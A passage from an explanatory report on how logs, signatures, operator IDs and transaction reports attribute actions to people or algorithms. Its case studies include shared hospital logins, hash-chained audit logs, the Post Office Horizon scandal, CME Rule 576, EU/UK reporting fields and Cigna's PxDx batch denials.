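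When a physician delegates order entry, the log can identify someone who authorised the order but did not enter it. *Persisting workarounds in Electronic Health Record System use* reports hospital interviews in which most staff denied sharing logins, but five members of the support team acknowledged that it happened. One physician imagined a busy colleague answering a phone call about a patient's medicine with "Just fix it, I'm busy". If the caller then enters the order under that colleague's login, the log identifies the colleague, who loosely authorised the medicine but may never have seen the dose.

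Someone who acts for another person should have their own credentials. *Shared Access to Patient Portals for Older Adults* makes this case for relatives who help patients online. When a daughter logs in as her father, his doctor cannot tell which of them is writing, but a proxy account in her own name makes it clear. Hospital software could likewise store two codes for a delegated order, one for the person who entered it and one for the person they acted for.

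### Programs, administrators and several logs at once

Programs have accounts as well. A service account lets one piece of software write to another, as when a scan viewer sends a radiologist's report to the patient's main record. If the viewer passes on only its own code, the main record will show the program as the author, and an investigator must find the radiologist in the viewer's log. (An AI agent working under a clinician's login creates the opposite problem, because a program's actions then appear under a person's name.)

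Matching logs from different systems can be difficult. *Health Care Worker Usage of Large-Scale Health Information Exchanges in Japan* examined networks through which hospitals share records. Some networks combined products from several vendors, each with its own log, and the central platform did not always record when a user opened one of the connected systems. User IDs were also incompatible across systems, so a clinician with a unique ID in each one could still be hard to trace between them.

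Administrators can break the link between a log entry and a person at almost any point. They can create an account in a false name, or reset a password and log in as the account's owner. Those who control the database may also be able to write an entry under anyone's code, or edit an existing one. Good systems record the use of these powers in a separate log, but this only helps if the administrators cannot edit that log too.

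### From clicks to clinical work

Even if every login is genuine and nobody has altered the log, it may not show who did the clinical work. A typical row, as reproduced in *Measuring Collaboration Through Concurrent Electronic Health Record Usage*, contains a worker's code, a patient's code, an action and a time. One worker in the paper's sample saved a patient's flowsheet at 2:14:25, opened the list of encounters 35 seconds later and reached the medications at 2:22:23. That worker could have been the patient's main doctor or someone covering for a colleague.

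Schumacher, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *A Feasibility Study to Attribute Patients to Primary Interns*, tested how well such traces identify the responsible person. At the University of Cincinnati Medical Center, five senior physicians noted each day which intern, a doctor in the first stage of training, was mainly caring for each patient. The researchers built models to identify the same intern from data such as who had written progress notes, placed orders and clicked in the record. Of the 1,511 access records, 116 belonged to a primary intern. The best model found 78.95% of these (its sensitivity) and correctly ruled out 97.61% of the others (its specificity).

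These figures are good for planning a doctor's training, which was their purpose, but less suitable as evidence about one person. If the same rates held across all 1,511 records, the model would find about 92 of the 116 and also pick about 33 others, so roughly one in four of its picks would be wrong.

Supervisors are harder to identify from logs because they may discuss a patient with a junior doctor and change the plan without touching the computer. Wang, Rosner and Rosenbluth (2022), in *Where Is the Digitally Silent Provider?*, studied residents who supervised hospital teams at the University of California, San Francisco. Their model selected the person active in the charts of the largest share of the team's patients, rather than the most active person in one patient's chart. This raised accuracy from 72.4% to 85.4% in children's medicine and from 51.6% to 69.3% in orthopaedic surgery.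 Records of AI oversight would have the same problem. If a senior radiologist tells a junior one in person to ignore the software's finding, the log will probably identify only the junior.

### Hash chains and digital signatures

Some organisations respond to doubts about their logs by making the logs tamper-evident. The usual method starts with a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a short string called a hash. The same text always gives the same hash, and changing a single character gives a completely different one. If the function is sound, nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same hash.

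To build a hash chain, the software hashes the first entry, then hashes the second entry together with the first hash, then the third together with the second hash, and so on. If e1, e2 and e3 are the entries, H is the hash function and "|" means joining two texts, then:

h1 = H(e1)

h2 = H(h1 | e2)

h3 = H(h2 | e3)

Here is a hypothetical hospital log with three entries. Radiologist Anna Lind is on night duty, and an AI tool checks brain scans for bleeding. The hashes are invented and much shorter than real ones.

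| Entry | Time | Event | Recorded under | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 02:04 | Login at workstation 4 | a.lind | 7c1e |
| 2 | 02:31 | Possible bleed on scan 118 | scan-ai | e94a |
| 3 | 02:33 | Override: no bleed | a.lind | 20bd |

If the patient did have a bleed, someone might delete entry 2 to hide the warning. Entry 3 would then follow entry 1, so an auditor recomputing the chain would combine entry 3 with 7c1e instead of e94a, get a hash other than 20bd, and know that the log has changed.

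An administrator could get round this check by recomputing every hash after the deletion. The hospital can prevent that by regularly sending the latest hash to another organisation, so that the auditor has an independent copy to compare. It can also use a digital signature. Software computes the signature from the hash using a private key, which the signer keeps secret, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature matches the data. The signature protects against an administrator only if they cannot use the private key, because they would need it to sign the altered log.

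Suppose the log is the same, but Lind ran to an emergency at 02:20 and left workstation 4 logged on. Omar Said, a junior colleague, sat down and dismissed the warning at 02:33. The auditor recomputes 7c1e, e94a and 20bd, and every hash matches. The chain proves that the entries have not changed since the software wrote them, but the third was wrong from the start because it attributed Said's dismissal to Lind.

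Giving Lind her own private key would help only if Said could not use it. Part 11 defines a digital signature as one that allows verification of the signer's identity and the data's integrity, but mathematically a valid signature shows only that someone used a particular key. The hospital's enrolment process links the key to Lind, but a signature made with it is good evidence that she signed only if she has kept others from using it. If her key was on a smart card and she left the card in the reader, Said's override could carry her valid signature. Requiring a PIN for every signature would prevent this unless Said knew the PIN.

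A hash chain also complicates honest corrections. If Said admits what happened and an administrator replaces "a.lind" with "o.said" in entry 3, the check will fail just as it would after a fraudulent edit. The hospital should instead add a fourth entry that corrects the third and leaves the original visible. To confirm Said's account, investigators would need evidence from outside this log, such as door badge records, phone records, or a login by Lind in the emergency department at 02:26.

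### The Post Office Horizon case

Computer records badly misled the British Post Office about individual people, in a case that became very public. The Post Office used the branch accounts in its Horizon system to decide who was to blame, as a hospital or bank might use a log, although Horizon did not involve AI and the accounts were not oversight records.

The Horizon computer system recorded sales and accounts at local post offices from 2000. Sub-postmasters ran these branches under contract, and the computer company Fujitsu operated the system. Every four or five weeks, each branch had to balance its accounts. Horizon used the branch's opening cash and stock and every transaction recorded since to calculate what it should hold at the end of the period. If the branch held less, the Post Office blamed the shortfall on the sub-postmaster's carelessness, fault or crime.

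The BBC reported in July 2025 that more than 900 sub-postmasters were wrongly accused because of the faulty Horizon system. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Post Office Horizon Inquiry Volume 1 Rapid Read* (2025) describes people held liable for small sums and others wrongly imprisoned. The first volume of the inquiry's report covers the human impact and compensation, but not who could alter branch accounts. According to Post Office Scandal's *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again*, the rest of the report could not appear before September 2026. The detailed findings on access come from an earlier court case that Alan Bates and other sub-postmasters brought against the Post Office.

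Blaming a sub-postmaster for a shortfall made sense only if the recorded transactions were real and had come from the branch. Mr Justice Fraser (2019), in *Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"*, found serious problems with both assumptions. He accepted evidence of 22 bugs that had caused lasting errors in branch accounts. In May 2000, one discrepancy of £6,343.07 inexplicably doubled to £12,686.14.

A detailed log could clear someone whom the accounts implicated, as a fault from June 2017 shows. A customer paid £100 to top up a prepaid postal account. The branch terminal's log shows that the request timed out. At 13:52:10 the screen displayed "Top Up Unsuccessful", and less than five seconds later, after someone pressed OK, it displayed "Top Up Successful". Horizon recorded the branch as owing £200, although only one top-up had gone through. In a support note, Fujitsu suggested that the cause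 was a faulty script "or a user error". Fraser read the log line by line, found no basis for blaming the user, and concluded that a bug was the cause.

The parties also asked the court whether the Post Office or Fujitsu could insert, edit or delete branch data without the sub-postmaster's knowledge, and whether Horizon logged such changes. Fujitsu had designed Horizon's later online version so that support staff could normally only read the live branch database. For an emergency change, its security team could temporarily give them a more powerful role called APPSUP. Fraser found that, until 2012, everyone in the support centre had wider permissions than they needed or were supposed to have. Both sides' technical experts agreed that someone with APPSUP could do whatever they wanted in the system.

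In September 2011 a Fujitsu employee wrote that it was "a security breach if any user write access is not audited" on the branch database, and that staff must attach session logs to any emergency use of the APPSUP role. The two sides disputed how often staff had used it. Fraser accepted the figure from the sub-postmasters' expert because the Fujitsu manager who challenged it had only an impression and had not investigated properly.

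These findings mean that a changed balance alone did not show that the change came from the branch, though they do not prove that a support worker caused any particular shortfall. A sub-postmaster might have made a mistake or taken money, a bug might have altered the figures, or someone at Fujitsu might have changed them. To distinguish these causes, an investigator would have needed Fujitsu's records of what its support staff had done. The Post Office was poorly placed even to ask for those records because, according to Fraser, Fujitsu had not told it about the excessive permissions.

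## How financial records name a person, a team or an algorithm

A transaction recorded under a sub-postmaster's branch could have come from a bug or from a support worker at Fujitsu. Futures exchanges face a similar problem, because they cannot tell from an order's price and quantity whether it came from a trader at a keyboard, software working alone, or software that several people were watching. CME Group, which runs four American exchanges, therefore requires trading firms to attach a code to every order and has detailed rules about whose code it must be.

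### Operator IDs at CME Group

Orders for CME Group's exchanges go through an electronic platform called Globex. Under Rule 576, every message to Globex, except administrative messages such as logons, must carry an operator ID, a code of 2 to 18 characters that stands for the person or team behind the message. The group's *CME Globex Operator ID Requirements* (2020) reproduces and explains the rule. Trading on Globex is anonymous, so other traders cannot see the ID, but the exchange can find out who is behind it.

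An individual ID represents one human being. That person may enter orders by hand, be solely responsible for an automated trading system that they monitor at all times, or do both. They may not let anyone else enter messages under their ID "under any circumstances", and risk disciplinary action if they do.

A team ID represents several people who administer, operate and monitor an automated system at the same time. When a firm registers a team, it lists each member with a role, such as trader, risk monitor or trading monitor. One member must be the head trader, typically the most senior person or the one primarily responsible for the team's activities. A team ID can therefore be traced to specific people, unlike the bank's "payments-review" queue.

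Firms cannot use team IDs just for convenience. They cannot put all their operators under one ID if some are primarily responsible for different systems, or for the same system on different shifts. If a team's members change between shifts, the new shift needs its own team ID.

The ID on an order must belong to whoever is monitoring the system when it sends the order. If one person launches a system and a colleague watches it overnight, the overnight orders carry the colleague's ID. An executive who is financially responsible for the system and makes the main decisions about it cannot appear as head trader on every shift. A person may use the same ID for longer than a normal shift, but must be able to show the exchange that they have an effective way to monitor the system throughout.

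A team ID covers only the messages that the system generates. If a team member intervenes manually, for instance during a malfunction, any message they send must carry their individual ID. The same applies to a risk manager from outside the team who intervenes. Risk managers who only review the firm's overall exposure do not have to be included in the team ID.

Each message also carries an indicator of whether a person submitted it manually or software did so automatically. The indicator matters most when a trader enters some orders by hand and runs software under the same individual ID, because the ID alone doesn't separate the trader's own orders from the software's. But the indicator records only how an order was submitted. If a trader types in a trade that an AI model recommended, the message is marked manual, and an investigator would have to look elsewhere to learn that a model was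 involved.

Clearing members, the firms that guarantee trades on the exchange, must identify the person or team behind each ID immediately if the exchange asks. They must also keep records of these identities for at least five years, ten times the six-month minimum for logs under the EU AI Act. For pooled accounts whose underlying customers the clearing member doesn't know, its historical records need not contain identities, but it must be able to obtain them or make the account's holder obtain them.

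### One trading system over three shifts

A hypothetical firm runs an automated system that trades oil futures around the clock. During the day, head trader Priya Nair watches it with Tom Becker. In the evening, Colin Grant takes over as head trader and watches it with Rosa Lopez. Sofia Marin watches it alone at night. At 18:42 the system sends an order ten times its usual size, and Lopez cancels it by hand. The firm's messages to Globex include these four.

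| Time | Message | Operator ID | Indicator | People behind the ID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:15 | Buy 20 contracts | OIL-DAY | Automated | Nair (head trader), Becker |
| 18:42 | Sell 200 contracts | OIL-EVE | Automated | Grant (head trader), Lopez |
| 18:43 | Cancel the 18:42 order | RLOPEZ | Manual | Lopez |
| 02:20 | Buy 15 contracts | SMARIN | Automated | Marin |

Lopez's cancellation is an override, and the ID shows that she made it. If Grant had noticed the order first and told her to cancel it, the exchange's data would not include his part. The night order carries an individual ID because Marin has no team. That ID identifies her as responsible for monitoring at 02:20, but it cannot prove that she was looking at the screen.

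Rule 576 is useful for establishing who could have intervened, but much less so for establishing who caused the problem. The oversized order identifies Grant and Lopez, but neither placed it. Nair may have set the limit on order size too high that morning. The order would not identify her, because the rule requires the IDs of the people operating or monitoring the system at the time, and she had gone home. Investigators could find her part only in the firm's own record of changes to the system's settings.

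It also depends on firms changing the ID when they should. If this firm left OIL-EVE on the system overnight, the 02:20 order would identify two people who were at home asleep. The code would be valid and the registration complete, so the exchange would probably need a staff rota or an interview to find the error.

### Who made the decision

European rules require trading firms to report who or what decided on a trade, whether or not anyone was watching at the time. An investment firm in the EU or the UK that executes a trade in a reportable share, bond or derivative must send a transaction report to its regulator, which in the UK is the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/590* (2017) sets out what these reports contain, and the UK kept its own version after leaving the EU.

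Two fields identify the person or algorithm behind the trade. Field 57, the investment decision field, identifies who or what decided to buy or sell the instrument. A firm fills in this field only if it made the decision for itself or for a client who had given it discretion over their money. Field 59, the execution field, identifies who or what chose the trading venue, the firm that received the order, or other conditions of execution.

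The regulation's preamble justifies both fields by the need to detect market abuse, such as price manipulation. It states that the people or algorithms making these choices may be responsible for the abuse. An algorithm cannot be fined or lose a licence, so the code identifying it is useful mainly because it can lead investigators to the people who built or ran it.

For a person, the firm enters the country code of their nationality followed by a national identifier. If there is no such identifier, the firm instead uses the date of birth and the first five letters of each name, padding shorter names with "#". Mia Vogel, a German born on 3 May 1990, would be recorded as DE19900503MIA##VOGEL. This code can identify Vogel across employers, which a user name like "d.okoro" cannot, but two people with similar names and the same date of birth could share a code.

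A firm must give each algorithm an identifier unique to its set of program code or trading strategy, whatever markets it trades in. The firm must use that identifier consistently and never reassign it to another algorithm. It is less clear whether a firm must assign a new identifier after retraining an AI model, since retraining can change the model's behaviour without changing the surrounding program.

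The table shows how the two fields could look if Vogel worked for a fund manager with two algorithms, one that picks shares (PICK1) and one that sends orders to trading venues (ROUTE7).

| What happened | Investment decision field | Execution field |
|---|---|---|
| Vogel picked the shares and ROUTE7 chose the venue | Vogel | ROUTE7 |
| PICK1 picked the shares and ROUTE7 chose the venue | PICK1 | ROUTE7 |
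| PICK1 picked the shares and Vogel chose the venue | PICK1 | Vogel |
| A client picked the shares and ROUTE7 chose the venue | Blank | ROUTE7 |

If ROUTE7 and PICK1 handle everything, neither field in the report identifies a person. Other rules may help to find one. In the UK, *General organisational requirements*, part of the rules on algorithmic trading, requires a firm's compliance staff to have contact at all times with the people responsible for each trading system or algorithm. The staff must also have either direct access to the "kill functionality", an emergency stop for orders, or contact with those who can use it. A regulator that has the code PICK1 should therefore be able to ask the firm who was responsible for it. But the clause does not attach these people's names to individual trades.

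### Choosing one person or algorithm

Many trading decisions involve more than one person, but each field allows only one answer. When several people in a firm make an investment decision, Article 8 requires the firm to report the one with "primary responsibility", chosen by criteria the firm set beforehand. The UK version, on the FCA's *Identification of person or computer algorithm responsible for the investment decision* page, has the same wording. The EU has since extended the approach to cryptocurrency businesses. Its 2025 rules, in the copy published by Springlex (2025), require these businesses' order and transaction records to identify the person with primary responsibility for a shared investment decision.

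Setting the criteria beforehand prevents a firm from waiting until a trade goes wrong and then picking its most junior employee. But the person given "primary responsibility" may not have supported the trade. Suppose three people on an investment committee vote on a purchase, and the firm's criteria give primary responsibility to the chair. If the other two outvote her, a firm that follows its criteria correctly will still report her as the person behind a purchase she opposed. An investigator would need the criteria and the committee's minutes to work out who had wanted the shares.

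Article 9 applies the same method to execution and explicitly covers a person and an algorithm acting together. For example, a trader might set a noon deadline for an order and leave an algorithm to divide it up and choose the venues. The firm must determine which of them was primarily responsible, again using criteria set in advance. If its criterion is the choice of venue, the firm would enter the algorithm's code in the field for every such order, however closely the trader had supervised the algorithm.

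Article 8 has no corresponding provision for an investment decision shared by a person and an algorithm, so it is unclear how firms should report a common form of AI oversight. If PICK1 proposes a purchase and Vogel approves it, the firm could enter Vogel because the purchase needed her approval. That would be reasonable if she had studied the company's accounts. If she approves two hundred proposals a day and has never rejected one, PICK1 seems the more accurate entry. Either way, the report omits one of them, so a regulator cannot tell from Vogel's code that a machine made the proposal, or from PICK1 that a person reviewed it.

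The firm can still keep a fuller record of its own, with the proposal, the approval and both identities, but these two articles don't require it.

### A code for an unnamed person

UK trading venues, such as stock exchanges, file reports about trades by firms that have no UK reporting duty of their own, many of them foreign. These reports will soon identify algorithms but not people. At present, a venue has to collect personal details about those firms' employees to complete the two fields.

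The FCA's *Improving the UK transaction reporting regime* (PS26/15, August 2026) introduced the code NPEX for these reports. A venue will enter NPEX in either field when a natural person made the decision but the venue does not have to identify them. If an algorithm made the decision, the venue must still enter the algorithm's code. The new rules take effect on 3 April 2028.

The FCA gave three reasons. Its work with venues suggested that having to hand over personal details may discourage firms outside the UK from trading there. The details are also prone to errors, because venues do not directly oversee the people concerned. Finally, the FCA thought that the information, though useful, might not justify the burden.

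The argument about errors seems the strongest. An exchange in London cannot see who was at a desk in Singapore, so it depends on what the Singapore firm submits. If the firm submits an outdated or mistaken identity, investigators may start by questioning the wrong person, whereas NPEX at least shows that they have to ask. The argument about value is harder to assess because PS26/15 does not give the number of investigations that began with one of these names.

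When the FCA needs an identity, it plans to get it from the firm that executed the trade, or to work with other public authorities if that firm is outside the UK. This will be slower than reading a field in the venue's report, and it will work only if the firm kept an accurate record of who decided. Under NPEX, identifying people therefore depends on the foreign firm's own files instead of the venue's report, and the FCA may have little direct control over those files.

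The change simplifies what more than 2,200 international firms must provide, but it does not apply to the reports that investment firms file about their own trades. If Vogel worked for a London investment firm, the firm would still have to identify her in its report, while the exchange could simply enter NPEX for a Singapore trader who bought the same shares. Some venues also wanted to stop identifying their members' underlying clients, but the FCA rejected this and the other further cuts it had considered because it concluded that they would all weaken market oversight unacceptably.

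Two other changes in PS26/15 affect how far these fields can be trusted. Some firms give clients direct electronic access, which lets them send orders to a venue through the firm's connection. Such a firm currently enters NORE in the execution field, but from 2028 it will enter a separate code, DEAU, so that the FCA can recognise these trades. Firms must also correct faulty reports going back five years by default, and the FCA is cutting this period to three. A report that identifies the wrong trader may therefore stay wrong if nobody notices within that period.

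### Senior managers and responsibility in advance

Operator IDs and transaction reports link people to particular orders, while the UK's Senior Managers regime identifies who is responsible before anything has happened. The regime began with banks in 2016, after the financial crisis showed how hard it was to hold individual executives to account, and later spread to most of the financial sector. Each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities, which the firm gives to the regulator. If the firm breaks a rule in that manager's area, the FCA can act against the manager personally, but it must prove that they failed to take the steps someone in their position could reasonably have taken to prevent the breach.

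Suppose the bank with the three analysts is British, and its head of operations, Helen Marsh, has a statement of responsibilities that covers payment controls. The FCA would know from that statement to question her about the thirty-minute timer that released P-4493, even if a junior colleague had set the timer before she joined.

That would not settle whether Marsh should answer for the lost €41,000. The FCA would first have to establish that the bank had broken a rule, and then look at what she had done about the risk. Her position would be weak if she had ignored monthly figures on expired requests, but much stronger if she had ordered her staff to change the timer and they had falsely told her they had done it.

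Under Rule 576, an operator ID can change three times a day, whereas the regime's statement of responsibilities can stay the same for years and covers an executive who may never have used the system. Each record can fill gaps in the other. Shift-by-shift records of who was monitoring would help Marsh show that she had organised proper supervision, and investigators could use her statement to identify someone to question when the people on shift had only followed a badly designed procedure.

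AI makes it harder to divide responsibilities in advance. A bank's lending model might come under the head of technology, the chief risk officer and the head of lending, and each could reasonably regard part of it as someone else's job. Even if one of them is clearly responsible for the model, it is still unclear how much that person must understand about something that specialists built and a supplier may update.

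*SMCR+ View* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Simmons & Simmons, reported in July that a bill to remove the regime's more prescriptive requirements from the main financial services statute had reached committee stage in the House of Lords. The firm expected the bill to become law by the end of 2026 but thought political changes could affect this.

### What MPs asked for, and the FCA's answer

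In *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (January 2026), Parliament's Treasury Committee criticised the FCA, the Bank of England and the Treasury for a "wait and see" approach to AI. It asked the FCA to publish practical guidance by the end of 2026 on how existing consumer protection rules apply when firms use AI, and on accountability under the Senior Managers regime, including how much assurance senior managers should have about AI systems that could cause harm. The committee also called for stress tests designed around AI.

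All three bodies rejected the criticism in replies published in April. Financial Institutions News' *Regulators reject AI “wait and see” criticism* (2026) reports that they said existing rules already apply to AI and that they would intervene in proportion to the risk. The FCA relied partly on its 2024 AI Update, which, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026), set out how the Senior Managers regime and the duty to look after consumers apply to firms' use of AI. The replies are a fair answer to whether the rules cover AI, but the committee had asked what the rules require of a manager in practice.

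The FCA commissioned the Mills Review of AI in retail financial services. According to *Report issued by the Mills Review* (2026), a summary by the law firm A&O Shearman, the review left the Senior Managers regime unchanged. But the firm expected the FCA to clarify how the regime applies to autonomous AI.

On 19 October the FCA published more detailed material in *AI in financial services* (2026), a collection of good and poor practices drawn from its supervision and from trials with firms. The law firm Latham & Watkins, in LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026), described the examples as a way to help firms apply the existing framework. Such examples do not bind firms, but before they were published Ropes & Gray (2026) predicted that compliance teams and boards would probably treat them as a reference point. If so, an example of good record-keeping could change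 what firms log without any change in the rules.

David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, complained in Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (18 November 2026) that the examples did little to clarify what the regulator expects.

Six days later the FCA added a page, *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), setting out its expectations for AI agents in finance. Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) summarised it as a reminder that regulatory obligations stay with the business and its senior managers. A firm therefore cannot blame the agent when something goes wrong. A manager such as Marsh already knew she was answerable for her area. Her harder problem is to decide how closely her staff must watch an agent, and which records she would need to persuade the FCA later that they had done so.

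## Approvals and overrides

Marsh's staff could give the FCA thousands of recorded approvals without showing that anyone had examined the AI agent's work. Software uses words such as "approved", "reviewed" and "signed" to record many different kinds of click. An investigator has to find out what the person did, and to which output.

An approval lets an AI output take effect. One way to test whether a recorded act was an approval is to ask whether the output would have taken effect without it, in which case the act was not an approval.

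Suppose a hospital's AI tool proposes lowering a patient's daily dose of a blood thinner from 5 mg to 3 mg, and the log has four entries about the proposal.

| Time | Event | Recorded under | Is it an approval? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 08:02 | Proposal opened | r.patel | No, Patel only displayed it |
| 08:03 | Proposal acknowledged | r.patel | No, Patel only confirmed that it had arrived |
| 08:10 | New dose accepted | r.patel | Yes, the pharmacy changed the dose because of this click |
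| 11:40 | Co-signature | m.ferris | No, the new dose was already in force |

The co-signature is the easiest of these to misread, because hospitals use co-signatures in different ways. Ferris co-signed three and a half hours after the decision had taken effect, so this co-signature was not an approval. If the hospital had held the new dose back until a senior doctor signed, Ferris's entry would be an approval too.

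Failing to object is different from approving. If the software applied every proposal at noon unless a doctor stopped it, the dose could change without anyone doing anything. The log might still list Patel as the doctor on duty, but it would contain no action of hers that counts as approval.

### Signatures that state their meaning

The FDA's Part 11 rules avoid this ambiguity by requiring every signature to state its meaning. eCFR's *§ 11.50 Signature manifestations* gives "review, approval, responsibility, or authorship" as examples. A later reader can therefore tell whether someone signed a test report as its author, its reviewer or the person who approved it. FindLaw's *§ 21.11.50 Signature manifestations* includes the next paragraph of the rule, which requires the name, time and meaning to appear on any screen or printout of the record, so a company cannot keep the meaning only in a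 database field that an inspector never sees.

The single word "review" may still be too vague to show what a reviewer was responsible for. BioPharm International printed a question from a company whose documents often had up to ten reviewers. The company listed their names and titles, but an auditor objected that it had not defined what each of them was supposed to review. According to the reply, the regulations offer little detail on this. The company could solve the problem by writing, for instance, "review of the dose calculation" instead of "review".

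Someone who signs under the label "responsibility" accepts a role. Their signature is good evidence of what they agreed to answer for, but it doesn't establish that they could have prevented a particular harm.

Part 11 does not apply to the blood thinner, but the hospital could borrow its approach. Patel's entry might then read "approval of 3 mg daily, after review of kidney results and current medicines". An investigator would learn far more from that than from "accepted", although it would still be Patel's own account of what she reviewed.

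### Denials in batches at Cigna

Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers, has faced years of litigation over whether its doctors' signatures on automated decisions reflected real review. Its PxDx system, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", checks the test or treatment on a claim against a list of diagnoses for which Cigna considers it acceptable. If the patient's diagnosis is not on the list, the system marks the claim for denial. A medical director, a doctor on Cigna's staff, signs off on the denial, which then takes effect.

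PxDx works from a list and may not count as AI. In its answer to a lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" but admitted having used it to determine whether certain services were medically necessary. Still, as in many AI systems, the software proposes a decision and a person approves it.

In March 2023 ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, published *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*. According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors used PxDx to deny more than 300,000 requests for payment over two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A company spreadsheet listed each medical director's total. Cheryl Dopke's was 121,000 for January and February, and two colleagues had more than 80,000 and more than 63,000. Former Cigna doctors said these figures were denials. One described the routine as "click and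 submit" and said that fifty claims took ten seconds. Dopke and the two colleagues did not respond to the reporters.

These records clearly identified who had signed each denial. When Cigna refused to pay for a $350 vitamin D test for Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, he received a letter with Dopke's signature. But the signature didn't show whether she had considered his need for the test or had only released a batch of claims that included his. Alan Muney, whose team built the PxDx system, told ProPublica that no doctor or nurse reviewed its cases.

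Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. It said PxDx was meant to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that nobody was refused care because the reviews took place after treatment. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing in which both sides summarised their cases, Cigna said that medical directors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial, and it called the figure of 1.2 seconds inaccurate.

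### The case in court

Patients sued Cigna in a federal court in California in July 2023. They alleged that their insurance plans promised that a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary, and that software had decided instead. Cigna replied that it had kept the promise, because doctors were the ones using the system.

Judge Dale Drozd of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected this defence in his *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). He wrote that Cigna was in effect reading the plan as letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button", which conflicted with the plan's plain language. He also considered a California law that allows only a licensed physician or another competent health professional to deny care as medically unnecessary. On the patients' account,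 doctors who spent 1.2 seconds on a request could not even oversee the algorithm.

Drozd had to assume at this stage that the allegations were true, so the patients still have to prove how the doctors worked. He dismissed their claim for unpaid benefits because they had not identified plan terms that entitled them to the money. He let some patients continue with claims that Cigna had breached its duty to run the plans properly and had competed unfairly.

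Drozd relied on Cigna's records to determine which patients could bring those claims. One of Cigna's medical officers stated that every PxDx denial produces a separate letter to the patient and the healthcare provider, and that no such letters existed for three of the six plaintiffs. The three suspected that Cigna often failed to disclose its use of PxDx, but they had no evidence to rebut the officer's statement. Drozd accepted that PxDx had not handled their insurance claims.

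Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents by August 2026, when the parties filed their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). They proposed that the patients apply by 29 October to sue on behalf of everyone in the same position, and that written arguments on that application continue until March 2027. The court has scheduled the trial for 30 November 2027. A similar lawsuit, *Snyder*, is under way in Connecticut, and lawyers in the two cases are sharing witnesses.

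### What review time can prove

Cigna disputes the average of 1.2 seconds, but the spreadsheet's totals are informative without it. One minute on each of 121,000 claims would take more than 2,000 hours, and January and February together contain only 1,416. If the total is right and the denials were all Dopke's, she cannot have read each patient's file in any ordinary sense, which a record of her name alone would not have shown.

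Review time is useful because it sets an upper limit on how much a reviewer did at the screen, but it doesn't show that the reviewer did anything. A doctor who opens a case and goes to lunch for forty minutes will still have forty minutes of review time in the log.

A short review time can also mislead if the reviewer did the work earlier. Patel might discuss her patient's dose with a pharmacist at the morning meeting, check the kidney results on paper, and then accept the proposal in two seconds. Her approval would be well founded, but review time alone wouldn't distinguish it from a reflex. Cigna makes a version of this argument when it says that its directors could work efficiently because the coverage policies already took account of the scientific evidence. But Patel's preparation concerned her own patient, while a coverage policy is written for everyone with a given diagnosis.

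Batches make the figures even harder to interpret. Suppose a doctor submits fifty denials after one minute, an average of 1.2 seconds each. The doctor may have glanced at all fifty equally, or spent fifty seconds on one doubtful claim and a fifth of a second on each of the others. The average is the same in both cases, so it can't be used to determine how much attention any one patient's claim received.

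The time a case needs also depends on the question the reviewer has to answer. A second is enough to check whether two codes match, but the software has already done that, so the doctor adds nothing. Whether a particular patient needed a test is a medical question, and answering it requires at least looking at the patient's record.

Even a careful-looking review can be wrong. When van Terheyden appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial on the grounds that his records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency. But the disputed test was how his doctor had found the deficiency. An independent reviewer then read his medical record and judged the test necessary, and Cigna paid. The second doctor's letter included a name and a rationale, and the rationale allowed an outsider to see the mistake.

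Cigna estimated in one internal document that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial, so a small number of reversals on appeal would not show that the other approvals were sound.

An organisation that wants its approvals to count as evidence of review could log which documents the reviewer opened, how many cases were in the batch, and whether the reviewer removed any. It could also include a few cases with known errors and see who catches them. These records would be just as useful when a user approves an AI agent's commands one after another. They would not settle whether a doctor who follows an employer's batch procedure deserves blame for the result.

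### How often doctors override alerts

Medicine has the longest experience with overrides, because prescribing software has warned doctors about allergies, doses and drug interactions for decades. Most of these alerts follow fixed rules rather than machine learning, but the doctor still has to choose between the software's advice and their own judgment.

Clinicians override many of the medication alerts they receive. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs et al., 2006) reviewed earlier research and found override rates from 49% to 96%. *Overrides of Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support Alerts in Outpatients* (Nanji et al., 2014) examined 157,483 alerts and found that clinicians had overridden 52.6%.

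A high override rate could result from careless doctors or poor alerts. To find out which, Nanji's team assessed whether overrides were clinically appropriate. They found that 53% were, but the share ranged from 12% for advice about patients with weak kidneys to 92% for allergy warnings. A count of overrides per doctor therefore wouldn't distinguish a doctor who dismisses nearly every allergy warning, and may be doing the job well, from one who dismisses nearly every kidney warning and is probably putting patients at risk.

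The reasons recorded for overrides are not very reliable. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (Slight and colleagues, 2013) compared doctors' reasons for overriding drug interaction alerts with the patients' charts, using 496 overrides from the 62 providers who overrode most often. In 121 of the overrides that the researchers considered appropriate, the provider had promised to monitor the patient as recommended, but the charts showed monitoring in only 43 (35.5%). In another 78 overrides, the provider stated that the patient had already taken the two drugs together, but the researchers found no evidence of it.

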